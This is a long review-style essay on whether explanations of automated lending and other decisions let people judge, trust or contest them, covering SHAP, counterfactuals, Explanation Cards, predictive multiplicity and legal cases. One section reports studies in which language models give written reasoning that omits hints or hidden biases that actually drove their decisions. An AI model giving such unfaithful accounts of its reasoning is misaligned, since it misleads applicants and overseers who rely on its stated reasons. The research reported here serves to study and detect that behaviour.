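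The pneumonia study suggests a reply to Robbins's catch. The researchers recognised a bad reason as soon as they saw it, although they could not have listed every bad reason in advance. A lender may also know that income and debt are acceptable grounds without knowing how much weight to give each, and machine learning can help with the weights. The catch is more of a problem for strange patterns, such as the time of day someone applies, because people cannot tell whether these are acceptable grounds even after seeing them.

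Alex London (2019) points out that doctors often have strong evidence that a treatment works but little idea why. According to Taylor, London concludes that it is misguided to demand explanations of all automated clinical decisions. Medicine is an imperfect comparison for lending because a patient and her doctor usually want the same result. A more accurate diagnosis benefits the patient, but a more accurate credit score may benefit only the lender.

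Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, defend explanation but argue that its moral value is only instrumental. They focus on the employee who uses the system. A bank employee who approves a recommendation without knowing the grounds for it can justify the decision only by pointing to the AI, and has in effect become the system's instrument. With an explanation, she can consider the grounds and either adopt them as her own reasons or reject them. This works only if the explanation is accurate and she takes the trouble to consider it. Selbst and Barocas, by contrast, think explanations have inherent value as a form of respect for the people affected, but they find that value hard to weigh against accuracy or fairness.

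### Where the three positions part

Almost everyone in this debate sees some value in norms, explanations and justifications. They differ mainly in what they expect each to achieve, and evidence is relevant to several of those expectations.

- Do explanation methods describe a model accurately enough for somebody to judge it? If not, the technical case loses much of its force, and nobody can easily check a lender's stated reasons against its model.
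- Do people who receive an explanation find mistakes that they would otherwise have missed, and do they find more if they also get the reasons for the rule? Vredenburgh's case for normative explanations depends on the second part.
- Does having to give reasons change what organisations decide? If it changes only what they write in their letters, sanctions would have to do most of the work.
- Could a regulator find the same faults by looking only at outcomes? The more often it could, the stronger Taylor's proposal becomes.
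- Do explanations make employees and customers more critical of a system, or more willing to accept whatever it recommends? Brand and Nannini need the former to be true, while Wasserman Rozen and colleagues fear the latter.

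## What a technical explanation reveals about a model

An explanation can help someone judge a model only if a very different model would have produced a different explanation. The two-fact scoring rule is small enough that a reader can check this by hand.

### Two lenders with the same explanation

Suppose a rival lender uses the same two facts and the same threshold of 80 points but scores people differently.

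| Income | Debt | First lender | Rival lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 30 | 5 |
| Low | Low | 40 | 90 |
| High | High | 50 | 50 |
| High | Low | 90 | 65 |

The rival approves only people with both low income and low debt. No manager would write such a rule, but a learned model could contain one.

The refused applicant, with her high income and high debt, scores 50 with both lenders. The rival's average score is 52.5, the same as the first lender's. With only her high income known, the rival's average is 57.5, and with only her high debt known it is 27.5. Her SHAP values at the rival are therefore

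income: [(57.5 − 52.5) + (50 − 27.5)] / 2 = +13.75

debt: [(50 − 57.5) + (27.5 − 52.5)] / 2 = −16.25

These are the same values she got from the first lender. But if she pays off her debt, the first lender will give her 90 points and approve her, while the rival will give her 65 and refuse her again.

A counterfactual explanation would distinguish the two lenders. The first lender would have approved her if her debt alone had been low, while the rival would have approved her only if her debt and income had both been low. SHAP would also distinguish them if both lenders applied it to the decision instead of the score. Her high income would then count +0.125 towards approval at the first lender and −0.125 at the rival.

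Many other rules give her the same SHAP values for the score. For any number t, one such rule scores the four kinds of applicant, in the order of the table, as t, 100 − 2t, 50 and t + 60. The first lender's rule has t = 30 and the rival's has t = 5. If scores must lie between 0 and 100, t can be anything from 0 to 40, so her score with low debt could be anything from 60 to 100. She can tell that low debt would gain her at least 10 points, but not whether it would get her the loan, because the threshold of 80 is in the middle of that range. If scores can go below 0 or above 100, she cannot even tell whether low debt would raise her score. With t = −15, it would reduce her score from 50 to 45, although her high debt has a negative SHAP value.

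### When an explanation is informative

Günther and colleagues, whose theorem about shallow trees lent Rudin some support, turned this kind of comparison into a general test.

1. Start with every model that the recipient of the explanation considers possible. Call this set F.
2. Keep only the models that give the applicant the score she actually got. Call these F(predict).
3. From these, keep only the models that the explanation also fits. Call these F(explain).
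4. Draw some more applicants at random and ask which patterns of scores the models in each set could give them.

The explanation is informative if, for a large enough sample S, there is some chance that the smaller set allows fewer patterns than the larger one:

Pr( F(explain) on S ⊊ F(predict) on S ) > 0

This standard is easy to meet. The SHAP values from the two-fact lender meet it because they narrow the range of scores the applicant could have with low debt from 0–100 to 60–100, though they leave her main question open. An explanation that only repeats the decision fails, as does one that rules out a few models without limiting anyone's score. The slope of a decision tree's output can be an explanation of the second kind. A decision tree sorts people by a series of yes/no questions and gives everyone in the same final group the same score, so its output is flat almost everywhere. Learning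 that the slope is zero at the applicant's position therefore excludes only the trees that jump at exactly that point.

Günther and colleagues proved that the common methods fail the test when the model could be arbitrarily complex, but pass it when the recipient knows a suitable limit on the model's complexity. A gradient, the first method below, lists how fast the output changes when each input is changed slightly on its own.

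| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative once the recipient knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any smooth function, even one with limited slopes | Slopes are limited and cannot change too quickly |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
| Anchor with a precision below 100% | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest one | A decision tree of any depth, or any smooth function | The tree's depth is limited, or slopes are limited and the lender also gives the score of the altered case |

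Anchors with 100% precision pass however deep the tree is. Counterfactuals that are guaranteed to be the nearest pass for both deep trees and smooth functions. With either kind of explanation, the recipient knows the decision for every case in a region. In practice, however, programs search for a nearby counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the nearest. The two-fact lender can guarantee this only because there are just three alternatives to try.

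The proof for SHAP relies on scores that the method ignores. With inputs such as income in pounds, the applicant's SHAP values depend only on the average score and on the scores of people who match her exactly on at least one input. A deep enough tree can put each newly sampled person in a separate tiny group that contains no one who matches her on any input, and can give that group any score without changing her SHAP values. A tree at most ten questions deep has no more than 1,024 groups, so it cannot do this for everyone in a large enough sample.

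SHAP fails even for additive models, which sum one contribution per input, if those contributions can be arbitrarily complex. The applicant would learn exactly what her income contributed but nothing about what a slightly higher income would contribute. Collecting more explanations does not help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them.

A lender could fairly object that nobody uses a tree of unlimited depth. In practice, though, a depth limit helps the recipient only if they know it. If the lender states that its tree uses at most six questions to reach a decision, the SHAP values support some conclusions that they would not support on their own. The theorems also cover only what the recipient can rule out with certainty, while an ombudsman might be content with what is probable. Günther and colleagues leave the question of probable conclusions for future research.

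Günther and colleagues still consider explanations useful for debugging. A developer who becomes suspicious of a model after seeing an explanation can retrain it and test it on new data, as Ribeiro and colleagues did, but an applicant who receives an explanation by letter cannot.

### Attributions that do no better than guessing

The applicant may want to know something simpler than the shape of the whole model, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower her score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a feature attribution can answer even that. Its results apply to any method that is complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output, and linear, meaning an input that doesn't interact with the others gets the same attribution it would get by itself.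 SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

Suppose she answers the question by looking only at the attribution. Her specificity is the chance that she is right about a model in which more income helps, and her sensitivity is the chance that she is right about one in which it hurts, taking the hardest model of each kind. The theorem states that

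specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin scores 0.5 on both, and always answering "it helps" scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second. No way of reading the attribution guarantees better results than these, because for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, there is a model that has both. One can build it by keeping the model's scores fixed near the applicant and adjusting them for people far away until the attribution reaches the chosen value. The theorem applies only to flexible types of model, such as neural networks, with inputs that vary continuously, so it does not cover the two-fact lender.

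The hardest cases may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For one family of very simple formulas containing a randomly chosen number, the attribution had the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and varied one input at a time around 20 cases. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing at identifying which direction of change would raise the output and whether an input mattered locally. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did better on simple tables, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

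People have relied on attributions for such conclusions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain entry criteria for a clinical trial had no effect on patients' survival in the trial. Shapley values close to zero do not imply this in general.

They suggest instead stating the question precisely and running the model many times with the relevant input changed. Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommended the same test to investigators. An ombudsman who can rerun the lender's model has little need for an attribution to find out how low debt would have affected the decision.

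Attribution methods also disagree with one another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that when Krishna and colleagues compared six of them on four benchmarks, the median rank correlation was below 0.5 between methods that many people treat as interchangeable. A rank correlation of 1 means that two methods put the inputs in the same order of importance, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. According to *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), practitioners cannot reliably resolve such disagreements. That paper also applies a single method, SHAP, to different models and finds that models can agree in their predictions and still get different attributions.

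Two methods can disagree and both be correct. LIME and SHAP gave the refused applicant different numbers for her debt, and each is a correct answer to a different question. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore recommends checking that two methods explain the same output, group the inputs in the same way and start from the same baseline, and then checking how accurately each was computed, before treating a disagreement as real. An ombudsman could avoid much of this trouble by prescribing the method and its settings, so that the lender cannot choose the most flattering version, though whoever provides an explanation can also manipulate it.

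### Explanation Cards

Counterfactuals distinguished the two lenders, but they have limits too. Amgoud and Cooper list properties that people might want from them and prove that no method can satisfy certain combinations of these properties. For example, no method can always give an explanation that contains only new facts and guarantees a different decision whatever else is true of the person. Low debt guarantees the refused applicant's approval only while her income stays high, and her high income is not a new fact.

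They also prove that no method can always produce a non-empty explanation, draw it from the person's own file and give the same one to everybody with the same decision. The first lender, for example, refuses three kinds of applicant, and no single fact is true of all three. An ombudsman who wants uniform reasons would therefore have to accept that some reasons will not come from the person's own file.

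Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, propose that providers disclose such conditions. In their example, a bank refuses a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account, and suggests a balance of $14,000. She plans to save the money over two years, assuming that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough and that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and earning a bit more. She may also assume that the bank would give similar applicants the same advice. With a complex model, any of these assumptions can be false even if the original counterfactual is accurate.

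An Explanation Card adds the range within which the advice holds. Günther and colleagues made one for a decision tree trained on German credit data. Its advice to an applicant without savings is to open a savings account and put 100 marks in it. Any larger amount also works, provided the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing makes no difference, but a new job or more dependants might change the result. The card also shows that applicants under 26.5 years old with no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings would get the same refusal and advice.

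The ranges also fix the mathematical problem. A counterfactual is informative if a region around it leads to the same decision or a region around the applicant leads to the same advice, and uninformative if neither region exists. A region could be too small to be useful, but the card would show that.

In the SHAP example, a doctor has a 43-year-old patient whose age has a SHAP value of −0.22. Doctors often see such values plotted against age for many patients, and they may conclude from a rising plot that the predicted risk also rises with age. Günther and colleagues show a patient for whom the plot rises with age while the predicted risk falls. This can happen because the plot shows only the contribution of age, and the contributions of other facts, such as chest pain during exercise, can change with age too. Their card takes the 50 most similar patients, varies the age of each and draws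 the largest and smallest resulting changes in the prediction. If the gap between the two lines is wide, the doctor knows not to rely on the plot.

A provider still has to write the card honestly, but a statement such as "the bank will approve you if your debt is low and your income stays high" is much easier to check than a list of contributions. An ombudsman with access to the model could test cases inside the stated range, and a single refusal would prove the card wrong. For a very complex model, the card may contain little more than a warning that the explanation supports no general conclusion. That may disappoint the applicant, but it gives the ombudsman a good reason to ask why the lender uses such a model.

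### Reasons that a language model writes

A lender could also give the application to a language model, a program that generates text, and ask it to reason step by step before approving or refusing. Researchers call the written steps a chain of thought, and call the chain faithful if it matches what drove the answer. The steps look much more like a loan officer's reasons than a list of SHAP values does, so people may be more likely to believe them.

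A common way to test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful is to add a hint to a question, such as "the answer is C", and see whether the model's answer changes. If it does, the hint had an influence, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment in which models usually adopted the suggested answer and argued for it, but almost never mentioned that the hint had influenced them. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that when Chen and colleagues (2025) ran such tests on models trained specifically to reason at length, the models mentioned their use of a hint less than 20% of the time.

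The written steps can also stay nearly the same when the conclusion reverses. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared pairs of answers to the same question. When a model gave opposite answers, the two sets of steps were 96% as similar as when it gave the same answer twice. The exception was GPT-4o, whose reasoning changed with its answer. However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which the steps tended to be faithful when the model needed them to solve the problem. A model might need them for difficult arithmetic but hardly for a loan application it could judge immediately.

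Planted hints are artificial, and real applications contain subtler influences. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for such influences in seven language models that decided on loans, job applications and university admissions. For the loans, it used 2,500 invented applications.

1. A language model read a few applications and suggested attributes that might affect decisions, such as religion or writing style.
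2. For each attribute, it wrote two versions of an application that were meant to differ in nothing else.
3. The model under test decided both versions and wrote out its reasoning.
4. The researchers counted the pairs with different decisions. If the attribute had no influence, about as many pairs should differ in one direction as in the other.
5. Another model checked whether the reasoning in those pairs cited the attribute. The researchers reported an attribute as a hidden influence if the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of them.

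| Version with more approvals | Models affected (of 7) | Difference in approval rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Woman instead of man | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Better English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| More formal tone | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Ethnic minority | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Minority religion | 1 | 3.7 |

The religious effect appeared in Claude Sonnet 4, whose reasoning mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where the decision changed. In one pair, the model called the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem in the first version, but said in the second that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Someone who read only one of the two letters would have seen an ordinary financial argument.

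The effects are small, and some may have other causes, because the two versions of an application might have differed in more than the intended attribute. About a third of the effects across the three tasks had confidence intervals that included zero. The method performed well when Arcuschin and colleagues tested it on a model they had instructed to favour certain applicants. It found 34 of 40 secret preferences and correctly set aside all 40 that the model stated openly. They also stress that a hidden influence is not necessarily unfair, and that a human has to judge whether it is.

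Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' backgrounds far more often than the other models did, sometimes to say they were irrelevant to the loan. Such disclaimers counted as mentioning the attribute. The attribute may still have influenced the model, so an ombudsman could not take a disclaimer as evidence that it had no effect.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that many tests of faithfulness treat a single answer as conclusive, although a language model can answer the same question differently each time. This is a good reason not to read much into any single pair of loan decisions. It matters less for the totals, because random changes would tend to cancel out over 2,500 applications. An applicant whose refusal might have been an approval an hour later would also have a fair complaint against the lender, whatever the reasoning was.

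Stated reasons do contain real information, according to Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models for decisions with explanations, for instance on whether a patient had heart disease. Five other models then had to predict what the first model would decide about a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers measured the benefit as

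(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 76% with it, the benefit would be 6/30, or 20%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the benefit ranged from 11% to 37% depending on the model. The model's own explanations helped more than those a stronger model wrote for the same decision.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car drive on, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it swerved. The best of the large commercial models misled less often than the smallest open ones, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among the commercial models.

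The two experiments conflict less than their titles suggest, because an explanation can help somebody predict most of a model's decisions while leaving out an attribute that changes a few in every hundred. A manager who wants to know roughly how the model treats debt may find the stated reasons helpful. But those reasons are likely to omit the influence that an ombudsman investigating discrimination needs to find, so the ombudsman would do better to compare the model's decisions on paired applications.

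Asking a language model what would have changed its decision is unreliable. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that the counterfactuals models give for their own decisions are usually valid only because they change more than necessary. When models aim for the smallest change, the change they suggest often fails to alter the decision. A lender could easily check a counterfactual by submitting the altered application to the model, and should do so before sending the advice to anyone.

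### Looking inside the model

Some researchers hope to bypass a language model's stated reasons by studying its activations, the numbers it computes while it reads and writes. This has worked in individual cases. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes a trigonometry problem to which researchers had added the hint that the answer was 4. An analysis of the model's internal workings showed that it had worked backward from the hint, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value would lead to 4.

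Getting such results routinely is harder. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected thousands of unexpected behaviours from language models and tested their causes by editing the prompts. In one case, the model Gemma was wrong in 26 of 30 attempts about what a piece of code did. The code used the labels "max" and "min" misleadingly. When the researchers replaced them with "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

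They then asked a second language model to predict whether a given edit would change the first model's behaviour. The second model could read the conversation, and in some runs it could also use one of three tools for interpreting activations. One tool answers questions about the activations, another describes them in ordinary language, and the third breaks them down into labelled features. None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the models they studied, even when they used predictors from three different companies.

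The same kinds of tools had succeeded in earlier tests, in which researchers trained a model to have a secret habit and other people tried to discover it. Karvonen and colleagues think those tests were easier because an implanted habit looks out of place in the conversation, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is already part of the text. The tools usually registered both the cause and the behaviour but not the connection between them. The tool that writes descriptions produced an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

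The internal approach may still work despite this result. The predictors could only read the activations, and methods that alter them or trace the model's internal connections might do better. The experiment also covered only behaviour that somebody can test by editing a prompt, whereas internal tools are most needed where no such test exists. An ombudsman can test most lending decisions this way, and a full investigation by prompt editing cost about $1 to $2, so it is a cheap alternative that requires no theory of what goes on inside the model.

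### Leaving the decision to explicit rules

If nobody can be sure why a language model made a decision, a lender could use the model only to read documents and let a fixed rule decide. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a system that does this for clinical trials, where doctors must decide whether a patient meets the entry criteria.

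1. Language models translate the criteria and the patient's record into precise conditions. They mark each one as found in the record, filled in by a stated policy, or unknown.
2. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all hold together, decides whether the patient is eligible.
3. A second solver finds the smallest set of conditions that would have to change to reverse the decision. It also lists the assumptions behind the decision.
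4. A language model puts the result into ordinary sentences.

The stated reasons and the decision come from the same calculation, so changing the decisive conditions always changes the decision. To test whether systems that rely on a language model throughout behave the same way, the researchers took patients these systems had rejected, edited their records to remove the stated grounds, and resubmitted them. Depending on the system, the decision changed in only 27% to 65% of cases. A clinician checked a sample of the edited records and found about a fifth of them faulty, so the true rates may be somewhat different. But even a large correction would leave many rejections whose stated grounds were not decisive.

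VERDICT did not lose accuracy in exchange. With GPT-4.1 as its language model, it achieved an F1 score of 0.900 on 552 patient–trial pairs, against 0.884 for the best competitor. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong acceptances and missed ones. VERDICT's lead was larger on a second set. In blind comparisons of 16 cases each, a clinician preferred VERDICT's explanation to one competitor's 13 times, with three ties, and to another's 11 times, with two ties. These samples are small, and all the patient records were synthetic.

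The guarantee covers only the steps after the translation. If the language model misreads the record, the solver will draw a valid conclusion from a false statement. The researchers traced 59 disagreements with the official answers on the second set and attributed 10 to misreading. Another 31 arose because the record left out some point and VERDICT filled the gap differently from the official judges. If a loan applicant's record included somebody else's debts, they would enter the calculation, just as they would enter Kroll's cryptographic proofs. But the applicant would at least see "high debt" listed as a decisive fact, with a link to the document it came from.

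VERDICT also needs written criteria to translate. Clinical trials have these, as does a lender whose rule uses two facts. A lender whose model learned patterns from past loans would first have to decide which of those patterns it was willing to write down as criteria.

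## Whether an explanation helps a person challenge a decision

An applicant whose refusal letter gives "high debt" as a reason can use that information for recourse or to contest the refusal. Huang and Grote separate both purposes from justifying the use of the model as a whole, which is up to the lender and its developers. They use "contestability" to mean having information the applicant can use to demand that the lender revoke, correct or at least review its decision.

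Recourse assumes that the lender and the applicant cooperate. When the applicant challenges a refusal, they are opponents. She has to find the mistake herself, and the lender may prefer that she doesn't. Huang and Grote's standard for contestability therefore requires only that the information show a serious possibility of error, so that someone reviews the case, though overturning the refusal may take more.

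### Advice for next time

Researchers have worked much more on recourse than on contestability. Huang and Grote describe two moral arguments for recourse. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that people can plan their lives only if they can find out how to avoid decisions that go against them. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien value recourse because it gives people options, provided the options are realistic. Telling applicants that they would have got an interview if they were three years younger doesn't give them an option they could take.

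A counterfactual explanation can mislead even when it identifies something the applicant can change. Karimi and colleagues point out that it describes what would have to be different but not how to bring that about, and often ignores how changing one fact affects others. For example, if an applicant pays off her debt from her savings, a lender that also counts savings might refuse her again. Karimi and colleagues propose modelling these side effects and looking for the easiest action that would still change the decision.

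Recourse also assumes that the refusal was sound. If the applicant's record contains someone else's debts, the advice to "reduce your debt" correctly identifies what would change the model's decision, but she could follow it only by paying off those debts.

### Which errors a counterfactual exposes

Huang and Grote go through three kinds of error, assuming that no human takes part in the decision.

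The first is discrimination, where a counterfactual can be powerful. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough by itself to demand a review. A counterfactual could have shown Kyle Behm, whom employers rejected after personality tests, that a better test result would have got him an interview. He would still have had to show that his bipolar disorder lowered the result and that it did not affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might not.

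Getting the right counterfactual is difficult. Programs usually look for the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, or for one the applicant can make, so they tend to omit race, sex and age. Huang and Grote think people should be able to rely on any counterfactual that would have reversed the decision, however large the change. But there may be many to check. An applicant might have been rejected as a white woman or as a man of her own race, but interviewed as a white man. Two yes/no characteristics give three combinations to test, and five give 31. A company that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can leave out the damaging ones, which Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call explanation hacking.

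A model can also be accurate in general but wrong about an unusual person. In Huang and Grote's example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and a counterfactual shows that his diet made the difference. The pattern is reasonable because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the pattern probably does not apply to him. The counterfactual helps him challenge the prediction only if he, or somebody advising him, knows how his diet and his disorder each affect iron levels.

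Counterfactuals are least efficient at exposing errors in the data. Suppose a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has recorded her debt-to-income ratio incorrectly. If it tells her what ratio would have been low enough, she can work out that hers already is, but if it tells her that a larger deposit would have been enough, she learns nothing about the mistake. Huang and Grote propose showing applicants the data on file and asking them to check it.

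### An error somewhere nearby

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, reach a more pessimistic result by defining what makes a decision wrong. They judge the lender by its own aims, which they take to be lending to people who will repay. They compare three decisions.

- The normatively correct decision is to approve the applicant if she would in fact repay and refuse her if she would not.
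- The epistemically correct decision is the best one given the kinds of facts the lender uses. If p(x) is the true chance of repayment for people with her facts x, the lender should approve her when p(x) > τ, where τ is the threshold it has chosen.
- The actual decision uses the model's estimate p̂ in place of p, and the facts on file, x̃, in place of her true facts.

The actual decision can differ from the epistemically correct one because the model is wrong, the file is wrong, or both. Freiesleben and colleagues set out four levels of contestability, with the strongest grounds for reversal at the top.

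| Level | What has gone wrong | Evidence that can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The lender refused someone who would have repaid | Overruling evidence |
| Epistemic contestability | The applicant's true facts warranted a different decision | Incorrect facts on file, predictive multiplicity |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about her or someone similar | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a sound intuition |
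| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for her or someone similar | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound intuition |

Explanation methods reach only the two lowest levels, even if the person's intuition is correct. A small example from the proofs shows why. Each applicant is described by one number, x, between 0 and 1, which is also her true chance of repaying. The lender approves anyone whose estimated chance is above 0.5. Its model wrongly estimates the chance as 2x when x is below 0.5, and as 2 − 2x otherwise.

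| True chance (x) | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | Refuse | Approve |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.74 | 0.52 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | Approve | Refuse |

The applicant at 0.20 learns from a counterfactual that the lender would have approved her at 0.26. If people that similar should get the same decision, one of the two decisions must be wrong. Here the approval is wrong and her refusal is correct. The applicant at 0.80 learns that the lender would have approved her at 0.74, an equally small change, but her refusal is a mistake.

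LIME has the same weakness. Its explanation for the applicant at 0.60 is that a higher x lowers the estimate, which is the opposite of the truth, yet the lender rightly approves her and everyone within 0.1 of her. Someone at 0.55 could learn from an anchor that the lender approves everybody between 0.25 and 0.75. She may know that people below 0.5 are bad risks, but that does not make her own approval wrong.

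Freiesleben and colleagues also found a conflict in a model trained on German credit data. The model refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344 marks but would have approved him if he had asked for 38 marks more. They chose him because, of all the refused applicants, he had the closest counterfactual, and they had set no limit on the model's growth. The model classified 68% of test cases correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct in 70%. The example shows that a model can make absurd decisions, but it doesn't show how often lenders use such models.

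The negative result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It concerns mistakes in predicting repayment, and Freiesleben and colleagues set discrimination aside. A counterfactual that changes only the applicant's race is evidence about how the lender treated her, rather than about a similar applicant. An error about a similar applicant may also meet Huang and Grote's modest standard, but most models make errors somewhere, and a lender could hardly review every refusal for that reason.

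### Evidence that warrants a reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that a lender should accept by its own standards.

#### Predictive multiplicity

Engineers make many choices that the data does not settle, including the random numbers that start the training. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals, which is called predictive multiplicity. Suppose a lender trains 100 such models, and 70 would refuse an applicant while 30 would approve her. If refusal is correct, 30 models are wrong about her. If approval is correct, 70 are. In general,

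chance that a randomly chosen model is wrong about her ≥ min(share approving, share refusing)

This bound can never exceed 50%. It is also the chance of error when somebody picks a model at random, not the chance that the refusal she received is wrong. And it doesn't depend on which way the majority went, so it is 10% whether 90 of the 100 models would have approved her or 90 would have refused her. She would have a much better complaint with 90 approvals, so the lender should report what share of the models would have approved her and what share would have refused her.

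*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) notes that multiplicity shows a prediction could have been different, not that it was incorrect. Multiplicity therefore seems a good reason for a person to review the case but a weak reason to reverse the decision automatically. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites research in which predictions varied most near the threshold and the variation disproportionately affected people from minority groups.

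The number of refusals this affects is uncertain. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that the problem may be far less severe than worst-case analysis suggests, because many different models can still make the same prediction for most people. A different score also might not change the outcome when an official makes the final decision. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), earlier research generally did not test whether it does.

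#### Incorrect feature values

The applicant with a stranger's debts on her record has the clearest case for challenging the decision. She proves that her debt is low, the lender reruns its two-fact scoring rule, and she passes the threshold. To reject her challenge, the lender would have to argue that its own model is unreliable. To make the challenge, she needs a copy of the facts on file and a way to find out what the model would decide with the corrected ones, neither of which an explanation provides.

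#### Neglected overruling evidence

Sometimes the file is accurate but leaves out something important. An applicant with high debt might have a signed contract to sell a flat next month, which will pay off all of it. If the model has no input for such a contract, rerunning it won't help. She has to persuade the lender that the sale changes her chance of repaying, and they will probably end up negotiating.

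Freiesleben and colleagues support this kind of evidence with a theorem that perfect predictions from more facts lead to no more wrong decisions, on average, than perfect predictions from fewer. Their proof works if the threshold is 50%, but the result can fail at other thresholds. Suppose a lender requires a chance of repayment above 95%, and every applicant has a 96% chance. The lender approves them all and is wrong about 4 in 100. New evidence then divides the applicants into two equal groups, with chances of 98% and 94%. The lender refuses the second group and is now wrong about 48 in 100: one person who defaults and 47 who would have repaid. More evidence reduces such a lender's expected cost of mistakes, because one bad loan costs it as much as many missed good ones, but it does not necessarily reduce the number of people wrongly refused.

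All three kinds of evidence depend on what the lender has recorded. Brandes (2026) observes in *Record Sufficiency* that nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that was never recorded. He examined 25 statements of reasons that online platforms filed in a European Union database after restricting content or accounts. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule the platform cited. This count is only a rough indication, because a language model did the coding and Brandes checked it.

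### What happened in 168 legal cases

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) looks for evidence that access to facts matters more than explanations do in real disputes. He divides failed challenges into five types.

1. Opacity: the applicant gets no reason for the refusal.
2. Explanation without evidence: the lender cites "insufficient credit history", but she cannot check this or compare her treatment with anyone else's.
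3. Evidence without a forum: she can show that something went wrong, but nobody will hear an appeal.
4. A forum without standards: somebody hears the appeal, but there are no criteria for deciding it.
5. Standards without remedies: a credit bureau admits an error and leaves the record unchanged.

Stewart collected 168 cases from 2012 to 2025 in employment, housing, health care, criminal justice, public benefits, credit and insurance, and online platforms. He coded access to evidence as full if the challengers had the inputs, the outputs and either the system's logic or comparable cases. Access was partial if they had outputs, or could see patterns in aggregate data, but lacked the inputs or logic. He counted a judgment, an injunction, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000 as success. Of the 168 cases, 48 were still ongoing, which leaves 120.

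| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 9% |

The quality of the explanation made almost no difference. In cases where challengers had access to evidence, they succeeded 94% of the time, whether they had received a detailed explanation or none. Four challengers had a detailed explanation but no access to evidence, and all four lost. The only success without access came when California's unemployment agency, which had locked large numbers of people out of their benefits, gave way to public and political pressure.

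Cases with full access appear to succeed less often than those with partial access only because of the platform cases. Stewart attributes all six failures there to Section 230, a US law that protects online platforms from most liability for what their users post. Without those six, all 45 remaining cases with full access succeeded. He concludes that a challenger must first get the evidence and then have a claim that the law recognises.

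The platform cases support this less than Stewart suggests. He codes *Gonzalez v. Google* and *Twitter v. Taamneh* as cases in which the algorithms were fully scrutinised. But the law firm Akerman quotes Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's opinion that both reached the Supreme Court "with no factual record". According to the ABA Journal's *SCOTUS sidesteps Section 230 case after absolving Twitter of liability*, the court decided *Taamneh* under terrorism law and declined to address Section 230 in *Gonzalez*. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, reports that a lower court had applied Section 230 immunity in *Gonzalez*. So in at least these two cases, the challengers lost before anyone had examined the evidence.

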